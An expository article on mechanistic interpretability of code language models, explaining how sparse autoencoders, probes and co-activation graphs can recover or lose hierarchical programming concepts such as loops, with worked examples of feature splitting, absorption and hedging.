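# How programming concepts are organised hierarchically in the internal features of language models

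## Programming concepts, features and the meanings of "hierarchy"

A code model is a language model trained wholly or mostly on source code, or a general model applied to code. As it processes a program, it computes long lists of numbers that contain information about the program, from the keyword `for` up to the algorithm the code implements. Interpretability researchers study the insides of such models and try to match patterns in the numbers to concepts a programmer would recognise.

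Programming concepts are hierarchical. A for loop is one kind of loop, loops appear inside functions, and functions implement algorithms. It is an open question whether a language model's internal features reflect any of this hierarchy, and the two lines of research that address it rarely overlap. Some researchers develop methods for finding concept hierarchies and test them mostly on ordinary text or images. Others study code models, mostly one level of description at a time.

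### One function, five descriptions

Here is a short Python function that finds the largest item in a list.

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for item in items:
        if item > best:
            best = item
    return best
```

A model receives this text as tokens, short chunks of characters that are often a whole word or a piece of one. The keyword `for` is one such token, but the same three letters can also appear in a comment or in a string like "waiting for input", where they don't start a loop.

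A parser turns the same code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree of constructs. In the grammar given in the documentation of Python's *ast* module, a `For` node has a target (here `item`), an expression to loop over (`items`), a body of statements and an optional `else` branch. In `largest`, the body of the `For` node holds one `If` node, whose body holds one assignment.

The variable `best` holds the best candidate found so far. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, call it a most-wanted holder, one of eleven "variable roles" that they take from the psychology of programming. The role depends on how the variable gets its successive values, so renaming the variable does not change its role.

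The program also computes a function, which maps a list to its largest item, and it happens to be written in the programming language Python.

Small edits pull these descriptions apart.

| Edit to `largest` | Token `for` | Loop construct | Role of `best` | Function computed | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the loop with `while` and an index | gone | changed | same | same | same |
| Replace `>` with `<` | same | same | same | changed (smallest item) | same |
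| Replace the body with `return max(items)` | gone | gone | gone | same | same |
| Translate into Java | same | Java's counterpart | same | same | changed |

Experiments can use edits of this kind to test what a number inside the model represents. If the number changes when `>` becomes `<`, it must depend on more than the presence of the loop, since the loop is still there.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

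Nearly all current code models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how transformers work. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block moves information from one token's position to another's. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, then works on each position separately. Each block reads the token's current vector through a linear map and adds the result of its computation back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts it into scores for the next token.

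An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer for one token. In the residual stream, this vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At the first `best` in `largest`, the model has not yet processed the comparison that makes the variable a most-wanted holder, so `best` could still turn out to be anything. Vasson and colleagues therefore insert a new mention of the variable after the statement or header that determines its role, and read the activation there.

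### Why one neuron answers to several things

Looking for a neuron that fires on for loops mostly fails to find a "for loop" concept, because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

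The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents a concept, and it can involve many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions, but each active feature then makes other features appear slightly active.

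Their smallest demonstration trains a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important, at right angles, and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to the reading for each neighbour. This false signal does little harm when neighbours are rarely active together.

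Code seems to meet the condition, because a token in `largest` relates to loops, comparisons and lists but not to database queries, regular expressions or the thousands of other things programs contain. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general case, in which there are far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. It also notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, so treating each concept as one direction is a working assumption with known exceptions.

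Ordinary training can also favour a mixed neuron without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. They consider one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for feature A alone, but falls to ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for either A or B. This reasoning, along with failed experiments, led them to stop trying to build networks whose neurons each represent one feature and to decompose trained networks instead.

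### Sparse autoencoders

The tool for taking them apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent, and the full set with its directions is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, fᵢ(x) is its activation on this input (how strongly it fires), and b is a constant offset. The encoder computes the strengths:

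fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

That is, it subtracts an offset, multiplies by a weight matrix Wₑ, adds a bias, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). The decoder multiplies each strength by the latent's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. The directions are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

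Without the penalty, a dictionary with twice as many latents as x has entries could rebuild x perfectly by giving each entry one latent for its positive part and one for its negative part. This reconstruction would be uninformative. With the penalty, the autoencoder has to find a set of directions from which it needs only a few to describe each token. If the model built its activations from a few features out of a large stock, those features are a good candidate for the sparsest description. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which appeared a few weeks before the work of Bricken and colleagues, rests on the same reasoning.

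Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from an MLP block with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Later designs limit active latents in different ways. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, use ready-made autoencoders to study a model as it solves Python problems. In these autoencoders, a latent stays at zero until it passes a learned threshold, and the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a version with no penalty, which keeps the K strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

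All of these designs limit how active the latents can be, which causes a problem for hierarchies. On a token inside a for loop, a general "loop" latent and a specific "for loop" latent should both fire, but firing both uses more of the limited activity than firing one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) identifies this as a cause of feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a specific one has taken over its content. In a related effect, feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows.

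Many papers use "feature" for the latents themselves, but it is safer to distinguish the two, because a latent is part of the researcher's dictionary and may not match a direction that the model uses. Tahimic and Cheng, for instance, found a latent that fires on signs of faulty code and also on foreign-language words. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The same uncertainty applies to a tree of latents, which could reflect the structure of the model or that of the dictionary.

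Another common method is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a chosen property from activations. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses logistic regression to predict a property of the program from the residual stream, then repeats the run with shuffled labels to check that the signal was in the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

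Steering tests whether a model uses a feature. The experimenter adds a vector to the model's activations, or removes one, and looks at how the output changes. To steer with a latent whose direction is d, the experimenter changes the activation x to x + αd, where α sets the strength.

Unlike probes, SAEs don't need a label chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody had thought to name, because in the evaluations they review, SAEs did no better than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts the researcher had already named. Not needing a label is an advantage when studying a hierarchy of programming concepts, because nobody knows beforehand whether a model has a concept of "loop", of "loop over a list", or of something in between that has no English name.

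### Four relations that go by the name of hierarchy

In a kind-of hierarchy, a specific child concept falls under a more general parent, as a for loop is a kind of loop. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, describe this relation as one where the parent is typically present whenever the child is. For example, the inputs that contain for loops are a subset of the inputs that contain loops. The presence of a loop does not imply a for loop, because it may be a while loop. A child may have several parents, so the hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph and not necessarily a tree.

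Python's grammar contains kind-of relations, though fewer than one might expect. In the *ast* module, each node's class inherits from a general class such as "statement" or "expression". `For` and `While` are both statements, as is `Import`, but no intermediate class groups the two loops. A researcher who takes all labels from the parser will therefore never test for "loop", even though programmers use that category.

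**Part-whole nesting.** The function `largest` contains a loop, the loop contains a condition, and the condition contains an assignment. An AST records this nesting. The loop is part of the function, not a kind of function.

Parts and kinds can produce the same pattern of co-activation (the firing of two latents on the same token or input). Python rejects a `break` statement outside a loop, so every `break` in valid code is inside one. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for `break` and another that fires anywhere inside a loop. The second fires whenever the first does, so on a measure of co-activation they would look like a perfect child and parent, although a `break` is a part of a loop, not a kind of loop. Grandien and colleagues use a definition broad enough to include such cases. They count a tennis racket as a child of tennis because it is a specific aspect of tennis. That may be sensible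 for the visual data they test on, but in code, where the grammar makes so many parts obligatory, the definition would count a lot of nesting as generalisation.

**Levels of abstraction.** The token `for`, the loop construct, the role of the variable `best` and the finding of a maximum all describe one piece of code, at increasing distance from its text. Lower levels realise higher ones, as when a particular loop with a particular variable realises the computation of a maximum. But one level does not imply the next in the way that "for loop" implies "loop". Many for loops compute something else, and `return max(items)` finds the largest item without an explicit loop. Vasson and colleagues point out that programs that compute a minimum and a maximum can share a variable role, and that two equivalent programs can use variables with different roles. A model could therefore represent all these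 levels well and still fail every test of whether a child concept's presence implies its parent's.

**Depth in the network.** Layers come in a fixed order, but the evidence only loosely fits the idea that early layers hold tokens and late layers hold algorithms. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) studied an eight-layer model of Python and measured, for each construct, the share of its characteristic neurons that respond to the construct but not to the bare keyword. For a group of constructs that includes for and while loops, the share drops from 4.7% in the first layer to zero in the second, reaches 9.7% in the seventh and falls to 6.1% in the last. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that its most abstract representations emerge in the middle layers.

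Elhage and colleagues note that what a transformer layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The keyword may therefore still be readable at a layer where the algorithm has also become readable. So the layer at which a probe succeeds indicates when information becomes available, but not whether one concept falls under another.

Authors also use "hierarchy" for rankings. Wilam's "four-tier hierarchy" ranks groups of Python constructs by how strongly the model separates them from their keywords, but no group is a parent of another.

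### Factors, which combine and do not nest

A program's language and the function it computes are factors, meaning properties that vary independently of each other. None of these relations holds between them, since Python is not a kind of maximum function, a part of one, or a more abstract description of one. Ten languages and ten functions give a hundred combinations, and a program's function can't be inferred from its language.

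Christensen and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Let f be the function, λ the language and s the implementation strategy (recursion or iteration, say). Their hypothesis is that the model's internal state Z for a programming task is approximately a sum:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Z₀ is shared by all tasks, and each other term depends on only one factor. The difference between the state for "largest item" and the state for "smallest item" should therefore be about the same vector in Python as in Java, because the language terms cancel. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same arithmetic with a network that processes images, where subtracting "ball" from "pink ball" and adding "elephant" gives a result close to the network's representation of a pink elephant.

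However, addition alone does not distinguish factors from hierarchies, because the vector for a for loop might also be a sum of a "loop" vector and a remainder specific to `for`. Factors and hierarchies differ in which combinations can occur. A child cannot occur without its parent, since every for loop is a loop. Two factors can in principle combine in any way, though Christensen and colleagues allow that some values may be incompatible in practice. The two structures therefore need different tests, and a model can pass either one and fail the other. A test for factors checks whether a change learned in one context carries over to others, for instance whether a vector estimated from Java and Rust programs turns "largest" into "smallest" in Python. A test for kind-of relations checks whether the child ever appears without the parent.

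Suppose a researcher finds a "for loop" latent in an early layer and a "largest item" latent in a later one, and the early latent fires on nearly every program where the later one does. This pattern would not establish a hierarchy with "largest item" at the top, because it could arise merely from most programmers using a for loop when they write out a search for a maximum. Running versions that use `while` and `max(items)` through the model would help to test this. If the "largest item" latent still fires on both, it does not depend on the for loop, and the two latents fired together because the test programs usually used for loops to find a maximum.

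## How a dictionary splits a concept and loses its parent

The dictionary size a researcher chooses affects whether the dictionary contains a "loop" latent. Because of feature splitting, a single latent that fires on every loop in a small dictionary may be replaced in a larger one by separate latents for `for` loops and `while` loops.

To observe splitting, a researcher trains several autoencoders on the same activations, varying only the number of latents. The researcher then picks a latent in the smallest dictionary, finds the latents most similar to it in the next larger one, and repeats the search through the remaining dictionaries in order of size. Two latents are similar if they fire on the same tokens or if the angle between their directions is small.

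Bricken and colleagues described the effect in 2023, using dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. Their clearest example is base64, which programmers use to write binary data, such as an image, in ordinary characters. The smallest dictionary has one latent for base64 strings, the next has three, and the largest has many more. Of the three, one fires mostly on letters and one on digits. The third fires on base64 strings that encode readable text, a pattern the researchers found after noticing its strong response to a token that decodes to six spaces.

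These latents also differ in what they predict. The digit latent makes another digit less likely to come next, because the tokeniser would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. So the split reflects a real difference in which tokens come next, one that few people would have thought to label in advance.

When Bricken and colleagues drew the links between latents for mathematics and physics, they found that latents from one dictionary both split and merged to form the latents of the next. Those links do not form a tree, so a tree with "base64" at the root may also be too simple. Many of the finer latents combine a token with a context, and one dictionary has over a hundred that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A latent for "`for` in Python code" would likewise have two parents, the keyword and the language.

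### Why merging is cheaper

An invented example shows why an autoencoder would lose a general latent. Let ℓ, f and w be perpendicular unit vectors that stand for "loop", "for" and "while". The model's activation is ℓ + f on a token in a for loop and ℓ + w on a token in a while loop.

A dictionary with three separate latents rebuilds ℓ + f by firing "loop" and "for" at strength 1 each. That takes two active units, and the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths (the L1 cost), is 2. Suppose the dictionary instead has a merged "loop and for" latent. Its direction is (ℓ + f)/√2, because the training procedure holds every direction at length 1. Firing it at strength √2 gives

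√2 × (ℓ + f)/√2 = ℓ + f

The reconstruction is just as good, with one active unit and a penalty of 1.41. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that if the directions did not have a fixed length, an autoencoder could lower the penalty without limit by lengthening them and shrinking the strengths.

Now suppose that 70% of loops are for loops, and that the dictionary merges "loop" and "for" into one latent but keeps separate "loop" and "while" latents for the remaining 30%. The mean number of active latents falls from 2 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The separate "loop" latent must be inactive on for loops, or the reconstruction would contain ℓ twice. An encoder with direction ℓ − f achieves this, since it gives 1 − 1 = 0 on a for loop and 1 on a while loop.

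| Latents in the dictionary | Mean active units | Mean L1 cost | Where "loop" fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop, for, while | 2 | 2 | all loops |
| loop, loop-and-for, while | 1.3 | 1.59 | while loops only |
| loop-and-for, loop-and-while | 1 | 1.41 | no such latent |

The middle row shows feature absorption in its on-or-off form. Its "loop" latent fires only on loops, so a researcher who inspects its strongest examples will label it "loop", although it misses 70% of all loops.

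In this small example, the full split in the last row has the lowest loss. A real dictionary has too few latents to give every rare kind of loop its own, so a general latent may survive to cover the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also distinguish absorption from splitting by whether a general latent survives, and propose nested dictionaries as a remedy for both.

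A dictionary can also reduce the number of active latents by combining unrelated properties. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents such as "blue square" can do it with one. In code, a latent for "sorting in Python" could arise the same way. It would fire on a subset of Python programs and look like a child of "Python", even though a program's language and what it does are independent.

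### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named absorption and first produced it on artificial data. They generated activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature (the child) fire only when another (the parent) did, as "for" fires only with "loop", and kept the child's overall rate at 5%. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent took on the sum of both directions, as in the middle row of the table.

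Training does not always reach this solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used a much more crowded set-up, with 256 features in 64 dimensions and about eight active at a time. In 200 training runs, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none contained a merged latent by the study's strict definition, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but with far more active latents than the data had active features. A further 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure also produced no merged latents. Plascencia lists the crowding and the use of the plainest kind of autoencoder as possible reasons for the difference from earlier toy studies. Calculating which dictionary has the lowest training loss therefore can't establish what a trained dictionary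 contains, which has to be measured on language models.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with spelling, because the right answer is always known. Every token that begins with S should activate a "starts with S" latent, and each word is a child of that concept. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name the first letter of a word, and read the activations at that word. They then compared a probe for each letter with the latents of existing autoencoders, and none of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as the probes did.

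In one case, a latent in layer 3 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires on that token instead. Its direction is only weakly aligned with the "starts with S" probe (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using "starts with S" on this token, even though the main "starts with S" latent did not fire.

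To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues proceed as follows for each letter.

1. They find the latents that together stand for the letter, adding one at a time as long as each noticeably improves a classifier built on them. This allows for harmless splits, such as one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l.
2. They collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
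3. For each word, they estimate how far switching off each remaining latent would lower the model's score for the right letter, compared with its scores for the other letters.
4. They count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect is well ahead of the second largest.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained on two other small models. The rate rises as dictionaries get wider and sparser. They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent fires weakly. The measure also fails in late layers, because the model has already copied the letter to a later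 token, so switching off latents at the word has little effect.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports the same trend with width and sparsity, both for autoencoders that penalise latent strengths and for those that keep a fixed number of latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It counts a case as full absorption when the main latents are inactive and some other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. This version is simpler to compute but omits the original check that the model uses the component.

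Papers also use "absorption" to mean different things. *HiPACE* (2026) asks separately whether the dictionary contains a latent aligned with the parent and whether a latent skips some members of its concept. It places the measure of Chanin and colleagues under the second question. In the loop example, the dictionary that merges only for loops does have a "loop" latent, but that latent skips some loops. So a report of "less absorption" may not show whether a dictionary has a "loop" latent at all.

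All of these measurements concern spelling and ordinary concepts. A parser could supply labels for a similar test on code.

### Narrow dictionaries mix concepts instead

Using a small dictionary to avoid losing general concepts causes another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows that when a dictionary has too few latents to give two correlated features one each, a latent for the first also picks up part of the second.

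A latent for the parent concept can tilt towards a child concept because doing so reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has room for one latent, and three out of every four loop tokens have the activation ℓ while the fourth has ℓ + f. A latent that points exactly along ℓ reconstructs the first three perfectly but misses f on the fourth, for a total squared error of 1. If the latent tilts about 17 degrees towards f, and its encoder reads along the same direction, the total falls to about 0.70. All four reconstructions now have some error, but the error on the fourth has fallen by more than the other three errors have risen combined. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because "for" only occurs with "loop", so the tilted latent is active no more often than before.

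Hedging only requires features to be correlated, not hierarchically related. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had been carrying parts of other features, they should lose those parts once the new latents can represent them. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give, and compared this with a copy trained for just as long without new latents. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionary size increased but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

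In one of their cases, from web code, they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML pages. Most of its direction came from an existing latent that fires on `rel`, an attribute that describes how a linked file relates to the page. Stylesheets are one of several kinds of file that pages link with `rel`, so before the addition, the general latent had carried part of the direction for a special case.

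Larger dictionaries have worse absorption and smaller ones have worse hedging. A particular size may suit a given purpose, but no size is known to avoid both problems.

### No size gives the final units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries approach such a set as they grow. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts).

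To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, they added latents from larger ones. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information the small dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the small dictionary already had that information and now represents it twice. As a shortcut, they classed a latent as new if no direction in the smaller dictionary was close to its own. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, 657 of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with one of 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries therefore add new concepts as well as splitting old ones, so a "for loop" latent that appears at a larger size may not have split from an earlier latent.

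A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the 49,152 latents in the first one's dictionary, tested whether those latents are atomic. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. For example, it split a latent for the Android operating system into units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, a language model was given the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

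The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, which suggests that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of concepts found in small ones. In principle, a second autoencoder could recover a lost "loop" from a large set of specific loop latents that share its direction. But the decomposition explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and it does not show that the parts are atomic. The study covers two models and no very large dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

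### What a missing parent or a split can establish

A missing "loop" latent is weak evidence that a code model has no concept of a loop. In the example, the fully split dictionary has no "loop" latent, yet every loop activation contains ℓ, and a probe that reads along ℓ would detect both kinds of loop. Bussmann and colleagues make the same point about punctuation, where the general direction persists inside the separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. The "short" experiment is stronger evidence for this point, because the model used a general concept while its latent was inactive.

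A split also doesn't establish that the model stores a tree, because some of the latents in a dictionary come from the text that the model processes. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their model, trained an autoencoder on the result, and still got many latents for single tokens and some that fired on parts of broad contexts such as code. They could make little sense of the latter, and concluded that training gives the model a richer structure than the text alone supplies. But a latent that fires on one keyword can appear even when the weights are shuffled.

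Even in a trained model, the activations alone may not show whether "loop" is a feature. Suppose the model has no "loop" feature, only a "for loop" feature and a "while loop" feature whose directions are 60 degrees apart. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such directions would be close because the two features have similar effects on the model's output. With suitable lengths, these two directions are exactly ℓ + f and ℓ + w. The activations would then be the same as in a model with three features, and so would the dictionaries trained on them, including any split from one loop latent into two. Choosing between the two descriptions takes evidence about how later layers use the activations. If adding ℓ alone, outside any loop, made the model more likely to write `break`, that would be some evidence that it uses "loop" as a concept in its own right.

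## Reading a hierarchy from features already learned

A trained dictionary is a flat list of latents that doesn't mark any latent as more general than another. Researchers have to infer any hierarchy afterwards, from when the latents fire or from their directions.

### Which latents fire together

If "loop" is the parent of "for loop", it should fire wherever "for loop" does. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, turn this into a recipe for building a graph. They apply it to a model that processes images, which they divide into small patches, but it works the same way with tokens. For each pair of latents i and j, they compute

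Cᵢⱼ = (total strength of j where both i and j fire) ÷ (total strength of j wherever it fires)

This is roughly the probability that i fires given that j does, with more weight on the inputs where j fires strongly. If Cᵢⱼ reaches a chosen threshold, i becomes a parent of j.

Suppose a "loop" latent fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample of code and a "for loop" latent fires on 600, with 570 tokens in common and all activations equally strong. "Loop" then fires on 0.95 of the "for loop" tokens, while "for loop" fires on only 0.57 of the "loop" tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, the graph gets an edge from "loop" to "for loop" and none in the other direction.

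Now suppose that absorption silences "loop" on 510 of the shared tokens.

| | "Loop" fires | "For loop" fires | Both fire | Loop, given for loop | For loop, given loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1,000 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| With absorption | 490 | 600 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The edge disappears even though the code and the model haven't changed. Unequal activation strengths can lower the score further. If "for loop" fires at only half strength on the 60 remaining shared tokens, the score drops from 0.10 to 0.05.

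Grandien and colleagues use the same method, also on images, and add several steps to clean up the graph. They ignore latents that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because a latent that fires three times could get a perfect score by luck. They set the threshold at 0.9, then drop small isolated parts of the graph and any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary, since such latents are often always active and have no clear meaning. Finally, they remove redundant edges. If "loop" leads to "for loop", which leads to "for loop over a range", the graph doesn't need a direct edge from "loop" to "for loop over a range".

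Some of these steps could work poorly on code. In a sample of Python files, a "Python" latent might fire on nearly every token and so become a parent of nearly every other latent. The 5% rule would then remove it, although it represents a real and very general concept.

Chains of edges can also mislead, because a threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee that a grandparent fires with its grandchild. Suppose "for loop" fires on 1,000 tokens, and "loop" fires on 920 of them. A third latent, "loop over a range", fires on 80 tokens, and "for loop" fires on 74 of them. Both links pass the threshold. But the 80 "for loop" tokens that "loop" misses could include all 74, so "loop" might never fire with "loop over a range", even though the graph shows "loop" as its ancestor.

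The results also depend on what counts as firing together. Wittenmayer and colleagues compare patches rather than whole images because cows and fields often appear in the same image, which could falsely link them. Whole files of code have the same problem. Most Python files import something, so an "import" latent would fire in most files that contain a for loop and could end up as the parent of "for loop". Comparing single tokens avoids this, but if "for loop" fires on the keyword and "loop" fires in the loop's body, the two never share a token and the comparison would miss the link between them.

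Even a perfect co-activation score doesn't establish a parent-child link. *Tree SAE* (2026), which compares the link to inheritance in object-oriented programming, describes a latent with three apparent children. One child represents a different concept from the other two, and the supposed parent fires with it only weakly and spuriously. The paper compares the parent's direction with the directions of probes trained to detect each child. The probe for that child was much less similar to the parent than the other two probes were, although the child's co-activation score was perfect.

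Some latents have several parents, of which a strict tree would keep only one. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), whose method learns the graph together with the dictionary, describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B with three parents. Each parent fires on most of the child's tokens but also on many others, and the child fires on only 11%, 38% and 5% of the three parents' tokens. All three parents fire together on over 90% of the child's tokens, and this combination identifies the child much more precisely than any one parent does.

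The graph depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Grandien and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on the same image representations. The graph for a standard design contained about 2,100 of its 6,144 latents, and this number barely changed when they retrained from other random starting points. A design that rebuilds each input in steps, each working on what the previous ones left over, produced an empty graph. Since the underlying model was the same, a missing hierarchy in such a graph is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

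The edges that do appear also don't always connect a category to its subtypes. In one of their graphs, a "pool" latent had both swimming pools and billiards as children. They attribute this to the image model's training on captions, where the two share a word. A common identifier such as `node` might link unrelated pieces of code in the same way.

### How parents and children lie in space

Parent and child concepts may also be recognisable from their directions. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) give one account of this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. According to Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, the account starts from the requirement that adding a concept's vector should make the model more likely to express that concept without affecting unrelated ones. So moving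 from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal but not the probability that the model mentions an animal.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier loop example, where a for loop is ℓ + f and a while loop is ℓ + w. Moving from the while loop to the for loop adds f − w, which leaves the reading along ℓ unchanged if f and w are both perpendicular to ℓ. In general, the account requires that

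(child − parent) · parent = 0

or, in words, that whatever the child adds is perpendicular to the parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a further part of the account, in which the children of a concept lie in a small subspace as the points of a polytope, a flat-sided shape. Three kinds of loop would form a triangle.

Applying this condition to a dictionary takes some care, because the child vector has to be longer than the parent. Many autoencoders fix every direction at length 1, so no two different directions in their dictionaries can meet the condition.

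How the dictionary divides the concept matters even more. If it has separate latents for ℓ and f, their directions are perpendicular, like those of two unrelated concepts, and only co-activation shows the link. If a merged latent with direction (ℓ + f)/√2 fires on for loops in place of the "loop" latent, the two latents never fire together, but the cosine between their directions is 0.71, so geometry shows the link. This example is idealised, and the overlap in direction can be much weaker in practice, as with the "short" latent, which pointed only weakly along "starts with S".

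Nava and Wyart argue that hierarchical geometry follows from how often words appear near each other. They take nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and find that nouns closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. The excess over chance falls roughly exponentially with distance. They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on this distance, vectors that encode co-occurrence will separate broad categories first and finer ones later. Word2vec, an older method for representing words as vectors, approximately builds its vectors from co-occurrence counts.

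A simplified example with four keywords shows why. Suppose two keywords have an association of 0.4 if they are of the same kind (`for` and `while`, or `if` and `switch`) and 0.1 otherwise, and each keyword has an association of 1 with itself. The eigenvectors of the 4 × 4 matrix of these numbers are its main patterns, and the eigenvalues indicate how much each pattern contributes.

| Pattern | `for` | `while` | `if` | `switch` | Eigenvalue |
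|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | + | + | + | + | 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 |
| Loops against conditionals | + | + | − | − | 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| `for` against `while` | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| `if` against `switch` | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

Word2vec keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so if it could keep only two, it would separate loops from conditionals but not `for` from `while`. The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones whenever keywords of the same kind are more strongly associated than keywords of different kinds. The calculation uses only pairwise associations, and no tree is given as input.

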